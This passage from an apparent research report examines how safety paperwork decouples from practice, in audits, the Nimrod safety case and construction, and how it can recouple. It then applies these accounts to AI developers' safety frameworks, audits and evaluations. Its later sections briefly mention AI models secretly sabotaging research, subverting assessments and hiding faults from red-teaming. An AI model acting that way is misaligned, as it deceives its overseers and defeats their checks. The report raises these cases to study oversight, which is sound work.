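The example is unusually simple because the fault is in the test. More often, the test could have produced bad news, but the people running it would not have accepted it. An analyst who gets an unacceptable risk figure may revise the assumptions until the figure becomes acceptable. Rae mentions people who make a decision and then carry out a risk assessment to reassure themselves that it was right. The ALARP justification that a firm commissions after it has cut the steel for a pressure vessel is blind in the same way, because no finding could make the other vessel an option again.

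Nobody in these examples has to lie, and someone reading the finished document may not be able to detect the problem. A long run of passes could mean that the equipment is excellent or that the test would pass faulty equipment too. Someone can find out which by running the test on a known fault, for instance by putting a dead detector among the others and seeing whether the technician finds it.

### What safety auditors look at

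Audits should be one way to discover such problems. Ben Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae examined what companies had to correct after safety audits. Most of the corrections concerned documents and the management system, and few concerned physical hazards. They called this "audit masquerade", because the audits gave comfort without addressing serious problems. *Decluttering Safety* (Lim, Lingard and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the result as a false sense of security.

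An auditor who finds an unsigned permit can ask for a signature, and the company can supply one the same day. The auditor then closes the finding, which improves the company's record of closed findings. But the signature does no good if the real problem is that nobody isolated the machine before the fitter opened it. Some findings about documents do matter. An auditor who notices that a permit names the wrong valve could prevent a death.

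More auditing does not necessarily solve the problem either. One Australian contractor told Lim and colleagues about nine audits in 20 days. Another dealt with four or five outside auditors a year, and kept rewriting its safety system to suit their different ideas of what it should contain. The hazards on its sites probably did not change as often as the system did.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in flight. It exploded before the crew could land, killing all fourteen people on board. The British government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the wider causes. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he concluded that escaped fuel had most probably ignited on a very hot air duct. The aircraft's design had put fuel dangerously close to the duct for decades.

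The Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft between 2001 and 2005 to identify hazards of this sort. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and thought a careful safety case would have been the best chance of preventing the accident.

He traced the failure to the assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than thirty years. The people involved therefore treated the safety case as a way of documenting what they thought they already knew. An engineer who starts from that belief will read an ambiguous drawing as harmless and treat a missing answer as incomplete paperwork rather than a sign of a possible fire. Thirty years of flying was real evidence against dangers that show themselves often, but weak evidence about a rare combination of a leak and a hot duct.

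When BAE Systems presented the work as finished in 2004, it had left about 40 per cent of the hazards "open", meaning that analysts had not yet shown them to be under control, and about another 30 per cent "unclassified", meaning that they had no settled rating. The document therefore contained no conclusion that the aircraft was safe from about 70 per cent of the hazards. Haddon-Cave found that the company had not made clear to its customer how many hazards were unresolved.

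The customer, the Ministry of Defence group responsible for the aircraft (the Nimrod Integrated Project Team), accepted the work. QinetiQ, a defence technology company the team had hired as its independent adviser, supported the acceptance without having read the reports properly. The project team later dealt with the outstanding hazards itself, on a basis that Haddon-Cave considered inadequate.

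Vaughan's structural secrecy only partly explains this. Three organizations shared the job, and each could suppose that another had done the hard thinking, but the open hazards were in reports that the adviser was supposed to read. Anyone who meant to use the safety case to prevent a fire on the aircraft would have had to settle those hazards first, while someone who just needed a completed safety case could leave them open.

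Haddon-Cave wrote with hindsight, but anyone could have counted the unfinished hazards in 2004. He wanted the RAF to keep safety cases but make them short and clear enough that people would read them. He proposed calling them "risk cases" and having people who knew the aircraft write them. On his account, these organizations had done a worthwhile activity badly, so abolishing it as clutter would have been a mistake.

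### Clutter on building sites

Two recent studies of construction reach a similar view, though most of their examples involve much lower stakes. Lim and colleagues interviewed 18 people in Australia from contractors, clients, regulators, trade unions, an employers' association and a consultancy. They sorted the practices they heard about into three groups. Misintended practices have no safety value and persist for the sake of compliance, excessive practices began as useful but grew too large, and irrelevant practices no longer match the work.

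Their best example of excess is the safe work method statement, which sets out the hazards of a job and the precautions against them. Australian rules require it only for high-risk construction work. A union representative described 32-page statements and said he had trouble remembering anything after the first few pages. The employers' representative described statements of 60 to 90 pages that everyone knew nobody read. Companies had responded by adding a Take 5 card to do what the statement was supposed to do.

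Long documents can also create hazards. One contractor repeated its rules for working at height in so many places that a single change in the law required about 20 updates. If somebody missed one or two, crews received conflicting instructions. Another contractor's representative spent up to 70 per cent of some weeks on administration and the rest looking at the site.

In 2026 Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues published a larger American study, *Safety clutter*. They held three day-long discussions with 29 experienced safety professionals, and one researcher then spent about 200 hours with crews at 11 sites. He followed them for whole shifts because workers in a pilot had found it hard to describe clutter in the abstract. At one site, the first of three pre-job meetings started at 6:25 a.m., and the job itself started at 9:25. A supervisor described the same crew being warned about heat in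 three meetings on one day.

Raheemy and colleagues conclude that clutter is usually a feature of how people carry out an activity rather than the activity itself. A briefing before a job may be valuable, for example, but holding it in a trailer hours before the work starts is wasteful. Of the eleven types of waste they distinguish, nine are conditional clutter, which better design or timing could fix. The other two are pure clutter, where the activity rests on a false belief or has outlived its purpose. One example of pure clutter is using a company's overall injury rate to judge its risk of fatal accidents, which they consider unsupported.

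This considerably revises the 2018 account, since it implies that a company should usually repair an activity before considering whether to abolish it. If a near-miss reporting system sends managers a dozen reports a week that nobody reads, it may still be useful, because someone could start reading them.

Neither study measured whether any activity prevented injuries, and Raheemy and colleagues say so. Construction firms also helped pay for the Australian research, and the American professionals belonged to the industry alliance that funded the study they took part in. Contractors would naturally like to do less paperwork, but union representatives and regulators, who did not have that motive, complained about many of the same documents.

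### Who decides that an activity contributes nothing

Safety work is clutter if it does not make operations safer, but people on a site are badly placed to observe whether it does. Suppose a ten-minute check prevents one death in every 50,000 jobs, and a crew does 500 jobs a year. The crew would see the check save someone about once a century. Its members could honestly report that the check had never done any good, and so could nearly every other crew. If the company had 200 crews and dropped the check on their advice, about two more people would die each year.

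So consensus among workers is poor evidence about whether a practice protects against rare disasters. It is much better evidence about whether a fifth induction is redundant, because workers can tell whether they have heard the same briefing four times. They can also tell whether anyone reads a form or whether a rule fits their job.

The managers who defend the check have not seen it save anyone either, and Rae notes that workers often praise a safety manager's favourite activities to him because their jobs may depend on his goodwill. At ten minutes per job, the check takes nearly 17,000 hours over 100,000 jobs, about as much as nine people work in a year. Those people might prevent more than two deaths if they spent that time inspecting cranes.

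Lim and colleagues warn that nobody has tested what happens when companies remove supposed clutter, and that companies might remove something protective. The Construction Safety Research Alliance, which backed the American study, plans field experiments, described in *Decluttering Safety*, that will measure the effects of removing particular activities. These should show whether supervisors spend the time they save with their crews, and perhaps whether minor injuries become more or less common. They are unlikely to reveal much about deaths, which are too rare on any one site for an experiment of ordinary size to detect a difference.

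For rare disasters, it makes more sense to test whether a safety activity works the way it is supposed to. If a check exists to find missing bolts, a manager can remove a bolt under controlled conditions and see whether the check detects that it is missing. If it doesn't, the company has learned, without waiting for a fatal accident, that the check offers little protection, and it may need to replace the check rather than just drop it. If the check does detect the missing bolt, the crew's low opinion of it is not a good reason to drop it.

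Some documents also protect people in ways the definition leaves out. A maintenance record may not help the fitter who fills it in, but it may allow an investigator to work out why a machine failed and warn the owners of similar machines. Rae does not object to documents like this. He compares clutter in a company to clutter in a living room, where one person wants to throw out a photograph that another wants to keep because her mother-in-law is coming to visit. He doesn't mind a company keeping a form only because the auditor will ask for it, provided its managers admit that this is why.

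## The opposing case: how ceremonial paperwork can become binding

Sociologists use the term recoupling for cases where a policy adopted for show comes to govern practice. For example, a form that a company keeps only because an auditor will ask for it may, some years later, become one that nobody can start work without. Power concedes something similar, that auditing can help an organization take a value seriously. The case for recoupling is stronger because it does not depend on the good intentions of whoever adopted the policy. A manager who wants only an impressive document still needs people to write it and carry it out, and has to let outsiders read it, and any of them may take it more seriously than he does.

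### Specialists who believe in the programme

András Tilcsik traced this process in *From Ritual to Reality* (2010), a qualitative study of one government agency in a post-Communist country over many years. Under pressure to adopt a new budgeting policy, the agency did so on paper, but its senior officials kept dividing the money as before. The agency needed staff who understood the new procedure to make its compliance look convincing, so it hired some. These recruits believed in the new procedure and had no attachment to the old methods. As their numbers and influence grew, the agency began to follow the policy in practice.

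On this account, decoupling can undermine itself. The more convincing the paperwork has to look, the more trained specialists an organization needs. Unlike a clerk who fills in forms from other people's notes, these specialists often care whether the paperwork is followed, and their careers depend on the programme's importance. However, Tilcsik studied only one agency, in a country where the whole political system had collapsed, and officials trained under Communism would eventually have retired regardless of the budgeting policy.

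*Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), a much larger American study, suggests that responsibility matters outside such unusual settings. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly examined 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002 to see which diversity programmes led to more women and black men in management. Diversity training and evaluations of managers did little alone. Workplaces that made a specific person or committee responsible for progress saw the broadest gains, and their training worked better too. The researchers compared each workplace with its own past, so lasting differences between employers don't explain the result. A new chief executive who cared about diversity could still have both assigned responsibility and caused the gains in other ways.

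Specialists can also fail. Tammy MacLean and Michael Behnam, in *The Dangers of Decoupling* (2010), studied a financial company that had a compliance programme while its sales staff widely deceived customers. The programme reassured outsiders, but employees could see that it had little to do with how the company sold its products, so they stopped taking it seriously and deception became normal. A compliance officer sales managers can ignore may therefore be worse than none, because her presence discourages outsiders from looking closely.

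### Winning arguments with the organization's own words

People outside the programme can also use its text. Suppose an engineer wants to delay a launch by two weeks to test a valve. With no written policy, she has to convince her manager that the test is worth the delay. If a published policy bars untested valves from service, the manager has to justify an exception, perhaps in a signed document. The policy shifts the burden of proof to him even though she has no new evidence about the valve.

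The fear of blame that Power described helps her, because a manager who overrules a published safety rule takes a personal risk. Following the rule protects him and may also protect everyone else. This works only if the rule is definite. If a policy calls for "appropriate testing", he can say that the testing already done was appropriate.

Cleckner and Hallett, in *Inhabited Institutionalism*, trace the idea that members rework what their organization adopts to a 1997 conference paper by Maureen Scully and Douglas Creed. Scully and Creed studied employees who campaigned for domestic partner benefits, and argued that people reshape a practice as it spreads and that the practice also reshapes them. A company's statement against discrimination would help such a campaign even if the directors had meant nothing by it, because they could hardly say they had not expected anyone to rely on it.

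### Outsiders who hold an organization to its promises

The Soviet Union and its allies signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 largely because it recognized the borders of post-war Europe. The Act also contained promises on human rights, which these governments presumably expected to constrain them little. The next year, dissidents in Moscow formed a group to record violations, and Czechoslovak dissidents later cited the Act in their manifesto, Charter 77. The political scientist Daniel Thomas argues in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) that such campaigns helped to end Communist rule. But the authorities imprisoned many of the campaigners first, and the Moscow group had to stop work in 1982.

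Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui looked for this effect in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), using data on government repression in many countries from 1976 to 1999. Governments that ratified human rights treaties did not generally treat people better afterwards, and some treated them worse. But practice improved in countries with stronger links to international campaigning organizations, which could demand that governments meet the treaties' standards.

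*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, in which Bromley and Powell set out means-ends decoupling, says that outside pressure on companies to make practice match policy has been growing. Niklas Egels-Zandén's *Revisiting Supplier Compliance with MNC Codes of Conduct* (2014) gives an unusually direct example of practice moving closer to policy, because he measured practice at the same four Chinese toy suppliers twice. In 2004, the suppliers were breaking most of the criteria he checked in their foreign customers' codes of conduct, and deliberately hiding it. By 2009, they complied with most of them. Four factories are too few to show how often this happens, but the study does show that suppliers that deliberately hide violations can later comply with most of the criteria they had been breaking.

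Westphal and Zajac found the opposite pattern at companies where large institutions held the shares. One difference is that a toy company can send inspectors to a factory and place its orders elsewhere, while an investor who can't easily sell has little to threaten the company with.

### Gaps that appear on the page

Even an insincere plan has to include specific details, and its author may discover while writing it that nobody knows them. For example, a planner who has to enter the number of buses available for an evacuation must ask someone how many there are.

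American officials learned a good deal this way in July 2004, when more than 250 of them met in Louisiana to plan for Hurricane Pam, an imaginary storm powerful enough to flood New Orleans. The exercise assumed that many residents would be unable to leave by themselves. The officials had not finished planning transport for these people when Hurricane Katrina struck in August 2005. *A Failure of Initiative* (2006), a report by a committee of the House of Representatives, concluded that every level of government had recognized the danger but had only partly applied the lessons of the exercise.

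The Nimrod safety case went wrong at the same point, when the people responsible for the aircraft accepted a visibly unfinished list of hazards. Writing can reveal a gap, but someone with money and authority still has to close it. A written record at least makes it harder for managers to plead ignorance afterwards, which may worry some of them enough to act.

### A school where accountability became real

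Tim Hallett's *The Myth Incarnate* (2010) is the best-known study of recoupling, and its findings are not encouraging. Hallett spent two years observing an urban elementary school in the United States. For years, much as Meyer and Rowan would predict, teachers had accepted accountability in principle but run their classrooms as they saw fit, and administrators had left them alone. Then a new principal set out to put accountability into practice. She monitored teachers in their classrooms and expected them to follow common procedures.

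The teachers called the result "turmoil". Hallett argues that they lost their independence and also became unsure what good work was and what they could expect from colleagues and managers, both of which they had known from their old routines. They came to remember the earlier period as orderly, whether or not it had been, and organized against the principal. Hallett was there at the time, so he could watch the teachers arrive at a shared account of their troubles, a process that a survey taken afterwards would not have captured.

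Cleckner and Hallett argue more generally that tight links between policy and practice can cause conflict, and can even cause an organization to lose legitimacy if its members think the new practices are ineffective or insincere. In their example, a company makes a real attempt to reduce inequality through its diversity policy. Established employees may find the policy unfair, while the employees it is meant to help may find it inadequate. Meyer and Rowan had said that decoupling protects organizations from such conflicts, and the school fits their account fairly well, because its peace had depended on nobody checking.

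An ethnography of one school can't establish whether the pupils learned more, which is a weakness in the opposing case because a policy can bind people and still be bad. Recoupling would move the chemical plant's technicians from the canteen to their pressure gauges, but the corrosion in the pipes would still go unmeasured. The plant would have exchanged one kind of decoupling for another and used more of the technicians' time. Power's colonization is arguably also a form of recoupling, in which the document governs the work and makes it worse.

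### Aspirational talk

The routes described so far require someone to enforce the text. Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argue in *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013) that talk can change an organization even when it describes ideals that nobody there has lived up to. CSR, or corporate social responsibility, means what companies say and do about their effects on society.

Their argument starts from the observation that speaking is a way of acting. When a chief executive announces that her company will stop polluting a river, she commits the company to doing so, and employees and critics can compare what it does with what she said. Employees may pay more attention to the announcement than the public does, since they can learn from it what kind of company they work for and what their superiors may soon want from them. The gap between the ideal and the practice then becomes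 embarrassing, and people try to reduce it. If critics attack every such gap as hypocrisy, companies will learn to promise only what they already do, and nobody will have a higher standard to hold them to.

This is nearly the reverse of Brunsson's prediction that talk makes up for missing action, although both accounts start from the same gap between talk and action. But talk about the future can also postpone change. A company that promises to clean up a river by 2040 can win approval today from people who might otherwise demand a filter this year. The executive who made the promise will probably have retired by then, and her successor can announce a more ambitious target for 2050. In a later article, *Timely Hypocrisy?* (2020), Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen distinguish talk that prompts action from talk that defers it.

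It is hard to tell on the day of the announcement which commitments will become binding and which will stay ceremonial. An early deadline and a named person who must answer for a missed target are reasonable grounds for optimism. The 2013 argument is theoretical, and Westphal and Zajac's evidence on executive pay goes against it. Empty incentive plans seem to have satisfied critics rather than encouraged them to ask for more.

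### The value of planning when the plan is wrong

Disaster researchers offer a different defence of paperwork, distinguishing the plan, which is a document, from planning, which is what people do together to produce and practise it. Dwight Eisenhower, who had commanded the Allied invasion of Normandy, said in a 1957 speech that "plans are worthless, but planning is everything." If he was right, people could learn something useful from writing even a fantasy document.

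New York's response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 is good evidence for this. The city had built an emergency operations centre in 7 World Trade Center, next to the twin towers. Officials had to abandon it that morning, and the building collapsed in the afternoon, so no plan that relied on it could have worked as written. Within days they were running the response from a pier on the Hudson River, where the city had been about to hold an exercise on responding to a biological attack. *Elements of Resilience after the World Trade Center Disaster* (2003), by James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, who observed the operation, found that the organization survived the loss of its building because its people still knew one another and knew what the centre had to do.

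New York also had a large budget, and its emergency staff dealt with smaller incidents all the time, so planning alone doesn't explain its success. But the case shows that planning has to leave behind a set of people who know whom to call.

A plan that a consultant writes alone has no such benefit. Erik Auf der Heide, an emergency physician, warned in *Disaster Response* (1989) of a "paper plan syndrome", in which a completed document creates an illusion of preparedness because the people who would have to carry it out neither helped write it nor practised it. BP's spill plan, which listed a wildlife expert who was already dead, looks like such a case. The Shoreham plan had a similar weakness, because the power company's employees could not get to know Suffolk County's police and officials by planning with them when the county did not cooperate. The argument therefore applies only to documents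 that the eventual responders helped to produce, and a reader may not be able to tell from the finished text which those are.

### Anthropic's account of its own policy

AI developers rarely describe what their safety frameworks do inside the company. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* is an exception, published on 20 May 2024, about eight months after the company adopted the first such policy and the day before the Seoul commitments. Anthropic was describing its own policy and wrote that it was eager to see other companies adopt frameworks, so it had an obvious interest in finding the experience worthwhile.

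Anthropic claimed that a written policy on catastrophic risk had been "extremely valuable". Staff used it to settle priorities and to discuss timelines, hiring and trade-offs, and putting it into practice raised questions that might otherwise have "gone undiscussed". The policy's security targets had especially helped the security team decide what to do first and persuade colleagues to accept changes. The company considered an insider's compromised device the most likely way for thieves to reach its models, so it was introducing a system that would give employees only temporary, minimal access and require more than one person's approval. About 8 per cent of employees worked on security or closely related work.

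Anthropic also had a specialist stress-testing team, which examined the company's evaluations and argued that the tests of Claude 3 Opus might not have revealed everything the model could do. Anthropic shared the team's comments with its board and summarized them in a report to the US Department of Commerce. Employees could report breaches of the policy anonymously. The company had also tried to state in advance which test results would indicate an intolerable risk, so that pressure to release a model would not loosen the standard, though it admitted that the thresholds might be crude.

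One would expect all of this if a policy were beginning to bind, but it is weaker evidence that the policy caused it. Anthropic gave no example of delaying a release or reversing a decision because of the policy, and developers' decisions in 2026 are a harder test. The company also had commercial reasons to protect its models, which it said would become more valuable to attackers. It called strong support from executives essential. That support might have been enough for the security team to win the same arguments without a published policy, and the policy might not have helped if executives hadn't backed the team.

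### When recoupling happens and when it does not

Recoupling seems to require someone inside the organization who wants the policy to work and has the power to insist on it. The specialists in Tilcsik's agency gained that power slowly, while the principal in Hallett's school had it from the start. The compliance staff of the deceitful financial company apparently never got it. In Westphal and Zajac's studies, a powerful chief executive could leave an adopted plan unimplemented for years, and nobody below him had the power to object.

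People who resent a requirement do not necessarily evade it. Horvath, in *Organizational Supererogation and the Transformation of Nonprofit Accountability*, followed 200 nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area from 2002 to 2016, using interviews, surveys and analysis of their documents. Their staff, much like the teachers in Hallett's school, disliked compulsory reporting and thought the standards suited their work badly. Yet the nonprofits did more than the rules required.

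Outsiders matter most when they can observe practice and withdraw something the organization needs. The toy suppliers' customers could do both. A government that signs a human rights treaty may face campaigners who can document abuses but have little to withhold, which would help explain why the results of these treaties are so mixed. If outsiders are satisfied with the document, as many of the investors were, the organization has little reason to do more than publish it.

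Recoupling also depends on how often the work is done. Budgets are made every year and schools open every weekday, so supporters of a policy can insist on it often and see whether anyone complies. A plan for a reactor meltdown or a huge oil spill may wait decades for its first use. Its supporters can insist only on the parts that people can check beforehand, such as whether the barge is loaded with boom and the warehouse holds the required amount of dispersant. Those parts could become binding while the central promise, to recover most of the oil, remained as doubtful as before.

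No one knows how often this happens. Tilcsik and Hallett wrote about organizations in which a policy did take hold, so their cases were chosen for their outcome, the same weakness that critics found in Clarke's and Power's studies. Westphal and Zajac studied hundreds of companies and found a great deal of lasting decoupling, but they looked at executive pay and share buybacks, where the person in charge of carrying out the policy often had the most reason to resist it.

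## What each account predicts about AI developers' risk assessments

Recoupling depends partly on whether outsiders can see what an organization does, and they can see some of an AI developer's activities much better than others. On Meyer and Rowan's continuum, a developer selling a model is close to the car makers, but when it claims the model is safe, it is close to the schools.

### Why AI developers are a mixed case

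A programmer can tell within days whether a new model writes better code than the old one, and she can switch to a competitor if it doesn't. She can't tell whether the model would help someone make a biological weapon, or whether the developer's tests would have detected this. Meyer and Rowan's argument therefore predicts that the same company will control product quality tightly and catastrophic risk more loosely.

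That control can be very tight at large technology platforms. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes site reliability engineering, the discipline that keeps big internet services running. Engineers and managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. If a service may be down for 0.1 per cent of a month, the budget is about 43 minutes. Once outages have used it up, new features have to wait. Executives can often overrule this, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review.

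Capability thresholds in safety frameworks are supposed to work in much the same way. But unlike an outage, which customers complain about the same day, a catastrophe prompts no complaints until it happens. Kroll and colleagues think a firm can bind itself where it has a long-term business interest in doing so, as with downtime and lost data. Where safety conflicts with the firm's interests, they expect only outside pressure, such as regulation, to bind it.

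Some safety claims are easier to judge than others. Users often try to get models to answer forbidden questions, and they publish their successes. Developers also have commercial reasons to measure some dangerous abilities well, because a model that can repair insecure software can probably attack it too. Assessments are therefore likely to be strongest on what a model can do and weakest on events with little precedent, such as a model secretly sabotaging its developer's research for months.

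*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) makes a related argument about ethics programmes at technology companies. It draws on Bromley and Powell's idea that means-ends decoupling is more common where results are hard to measure, where insiders champion an outside cause, and where outside demands are fragmented. All three conditions seem to hold for catastrophic risk. If so, sincere safety staff may carry out a policy faithfully without making anyone safer.

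### The predictions

| Account | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Meyer and Rowan | Safety frameworks look alike, while the practice behind them varies | Developers with similar frameworks also test and restrict their models in similar ways |
| Meyer and Rowan | Developers keep inspection light | A developer gives inspectors wide access before a law or scandal forces it to |
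| Meyer and Rowan | Developers are less open about loosened commitments than about new ones | Their announcements identify both equally often |
| Clarke | Confidence about catastrophes comes from tests on smaller, easier problems | The tests come close to the real danger, or the document admits that they don't |
| Clarke | The document gives staff little help when the event comes | Staff follow it in an emergency, and it works |
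| Power | Effort moves to whatever auditors can check | Developers put as much effort into safety work that no auditor asks about |
| Power | Failures lead to more auditing | People drop or redesign the audits that missed the problem |
| Rae and colleagues | Documents grow and duplicate each other | Developers merge or drop documents that add nothing |
| Rae and colleagues | Some tests could not have stopped a release | Developers say beforehand which result would stop it, and show that the test can produce that result |
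| The opposing case | Commitments become tighter | Developers loosen commitments once they become expensive |
| The opposing case | The written policy causes some costly decisions | Costly decisions follow only from incidents, laws or commercial pressure |

The predictions given for Clarke and for Rae and colleagues are this report's inferences from their work on other industries. Other writers have already applied Meyer and Rowan's account, Power's account and parts of the opposing case to AI, though often to AI ethics or documentation in general rather than to catastrophic risk.

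### Similar frameworks and silent revisions

*All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) finds similar "bones" in the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. This is weak evidence of ceremonial compliance, because sensible engineers copying a good idea would also produce similar documents. Meyer and Rowan make a more distinctive prediction, that practice varies even when documents are similar, but outsiders find practice much harder to compare. Light inspection is also ambiguous evidence, because a developer may have honest security reasons for restricting access to its models.

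The prediction about loosened commitments is easier to test, because the old and new versions of most frameworks are public. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) contrasts what decoupling and Vaughan's structural secrecy predict about silent revisions, which are material changes to a published commitment that the developer's own account of the revision does not identify. If structural secrecy is the cause, the people who write the account describe the changes they had in mind and miss the others, so they have no reason to miss loosened commitments more often than tightened ones. Decoupling predicts that they will more often leave out changes that make the company look worse, such as loosened commitments.

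Zhu found the pattern that decoupling predicts: 70 per cent of weakened commitments went unmentioned, compared with 52 per cent of strengthened ones. He does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, and suggests that the people who write the accounts of these changes may simply champion the new measures. That possibility makes the result weaker evidence for decoupling, because enthusiasm for new measures would produce the same difference even in a company that did not care about legitimacy.

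### Borrowed confidence

Clarke's planners treated a huge oil spill as a larger version of a small one. An AI developer would do something similar if it tested a model on single questions and then claimed to know how the model would behave over weeks of unsupervised work. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) comes close to this argument without using Clarke's terms. It warns that benchmark scores can become the effective justification for deploying a system, even though scores from single exchanges may reveal little about long conversations, tool use, or attackers who adapt.

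*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is probably the closest to a Clarke-style criticism of AI developers. MIRI is a non-profit that regards human extinction as a serious risk of advanced AI. It examined five developers' documents, some of which have since been replaced, and argued that the companies communicate in ways that "hide the hard problems". MIRI also points out that an AI system might actively subvert the assessment, a difficulty that Clarke's planners never had.

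*Security practices in AI development* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It examines two common safety tools, neither of which can guarantee safety. In the first, developers train a model on people's preferences between possible answers, but people give inconsistent preferences and the model may generalize wrongly from them. In the second, red teaming, testers try to provoke the model into harmful behaviour, and developers then retrain it on the prompts that worked. Testing covers only a small sample, since even a simple program can run in more ways than anyone can check, and a model that has learned to hide its faults could still pass.

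Spelda and Stritecky argue that developers fill the gap between these tools and the safety they promise with routines and public announcements that make their claims acceptable. This resembles Meyer and Rowan's account, but the paper applies the political scientist Didier Bigo's theory of securitization, which he developed to study how officials manage public unease about matters such as migration and terrorism. The paper therefore supports the general suspicion but doesn't apply any of the accounts in the table. It also sets a demanding standard, since a bridge test that catches most faults is worth having even though no test can guarantee that the bridge will stand.

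Clarke's other prediction can be tested only in an emergency. After an oil spill, investigators could compare the plan with what crews did hour by hour. After an AI incident, they would need to know whether anyone opened the safety framework, which instructions they followed, and whether those instructions helped. If a developer contained a rogue system quickly by improvising, that would not disprove the prediction.

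### Auditable work and tests that cannot fail

*Auditing of AI* (2024) brought Power's description of auditing as a "ritual of verification" into the debate about auditing AI systems. Kroll and colleagues apply his phrase "expensive but meaningless rituals" to the documentation of datasets and models. They think a record can help if people use it to argue about requirements, decide on deployment and investigate failures, but does very little if someone fills it in afterwards to tick a box. They also draw on the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who studied how employers responded to anti-discrimination law with offices and procedures that looked like compliance but may have changed little.

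Supporters of outside audits share some of Power's worries. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that audits could turn into "a checkbox exercise" and suggests having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. This would expose a careless auditor, but two careful auditors could still check the same paperwork, agree, and both miss that a model is dangerous.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) adds that reviewers who also sell a developer other services may be too lenient, and that well-paid employees may hold back what they know. It recommends that developers write more specific commitments, which are easier for reviewers to check. This is good advice, but Power would then expect staff to concentrate on the parts that reviewers check. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of testing behaviour, reports that outside evaluation has grown while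 the largest developers other than Anthropic have moved away from ambitious attempts to work out how models function internally. That fits Power's prediction, though researchers may simply have found other methods more useful.

Frimpong (2026), in *The Governance Inversion Hypothesis*, goes further than Power. He proposes that growing regulation can leave an organization with more committees and procedures but less control over its AI, because authority is divided among departments that can each delay a decision but cannot make one. His propositions are untested and mainly concern organizations that buy AI, such as banks and hospitals. One of his main mechanisms, dependence on outside suppliers, applies much less to developers because they control their own models.

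Rae and colleagues care less about a document's length than about whether any of its findings could have changed the decision. Longer documents are weak evidence of clutter, since a more capable model gives its developer more to report. Some duplication is also legitimate, as when regulators and the public get separate versions. A test that could not have stopped a release is much harder to defend. Suppose a company has announced a launch date, and an evaluation returns an alarming score that nobody is prepared to act on. The evaluators instead spend the remaining week looking for reasons why the score overstates the danger.

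Evaluators could check for the other kind of probative blindness, in which the test itself misses the danger, by running the test on a model that colleagues have trained to have the dangerous ability. This is like putting a dead gas detector among working ones to see whether an inspection finds it. If the altered model passes, then passing the test is very little evidence that the original model lacks the ability.

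### Signs that a policy binds

Stricter wording in a framework is only a first sign of recoupling, because a company can add strict commitments and ignore them. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) suggests separating what a framework requires from what it only encourages or allows. This is useful because only the requirements are much help to an engineer who wants to delay a release.

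Weakly worded commitments can still lead to change. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024) describes how people working on AI ethics inside technology companies can reduce decoupling by presenting the changes they want in terms of the company's existing priorities. They act on a commitment as though the company had meant it. Kroll and colleagues' account of reliability engineering suggests that this is easier when leaders have already accepted a rule, because staff can then point to a used-up error budget instead of arguing about every launch from scratch.

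The most convincing evidence would be a costly decision that the company would not have made without the policy. Ideally, records from before the decision would show staff citing a particular clause and managers objecting to the expense, and the company would then follow the clause anyway.

### Whether ceremony can explain everything

A determined skeptic can explain any outcome as ceremony. If a developer releases a model, the skeptic can call the assessment a formality, and if the developer delays the model, the skeptic can call the delay a display of caution. The skeptic can also claim that a framework hides what the company does, whether it is short and leaves out the details or long and obscures them. Believers in recoupling can protect their view just as easily by saying that an empty commitment has not become binding yet, so they need to state how long they will wait before concluding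 that it won't.

The remedy is to state beforehand what would count against each account, and to give most weight to predictions that would not also be true of a sincere and competent developer. Such a developer might copy a rival's good framework, write longer reports as its models improve, and ask for better audits after a failure. It would have no obvious reason to run tests that could not affect a release, or to let its policy lapse whenever following it became expensive, so evidence of either deserves more weight than similar formats or long documents.

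The accounts also make conflicting predictions. Meyer and Rowan expect organizations to avoid inspection, while Power's later work predicts that staff will come to welcome it. If developers begin to invite more inspectors without being pushed, that counts against Meyer and Rowan. A skeptic could then use Power to defend the general idea of ceremony, but would have to admit that the first prediction failed. Zhu's comparison is a good model because it used something readers can count to compare two theories whose predictions could differ.

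In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) apply Vaughan's work to AI companies. Drawing on the loss of Challenger, the Three Mile Island accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, they argue that a company can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster. That is possible, but it means that a completed process is no evidence against their account. They acknowledge that their cases show how drift works, but not how often it ends in failure.

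Part of Barkett and colleagues' argument can be tested, though. They claim that commercial pressure has changed who must prove what. People who wanted to release a model used to have to prove that it was safe, but now people who want to wait must prove that it is dangerous. The minutes of release meetings could show whether this has happened, as could the written records of safety objections and responses that they recommend companies keep. Published documents alone cannot establish whether companies follow their commitments, as *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* concedes about its own grades.

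### How much an "acceptable" verdict reveals

Most published risk assessments conclude that the risk is acceptable. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) observes that a yes-or-no claim like this raises the question of how much confidence it deserves. That depends partly on how often a worthless process would have reached the same conclusion.

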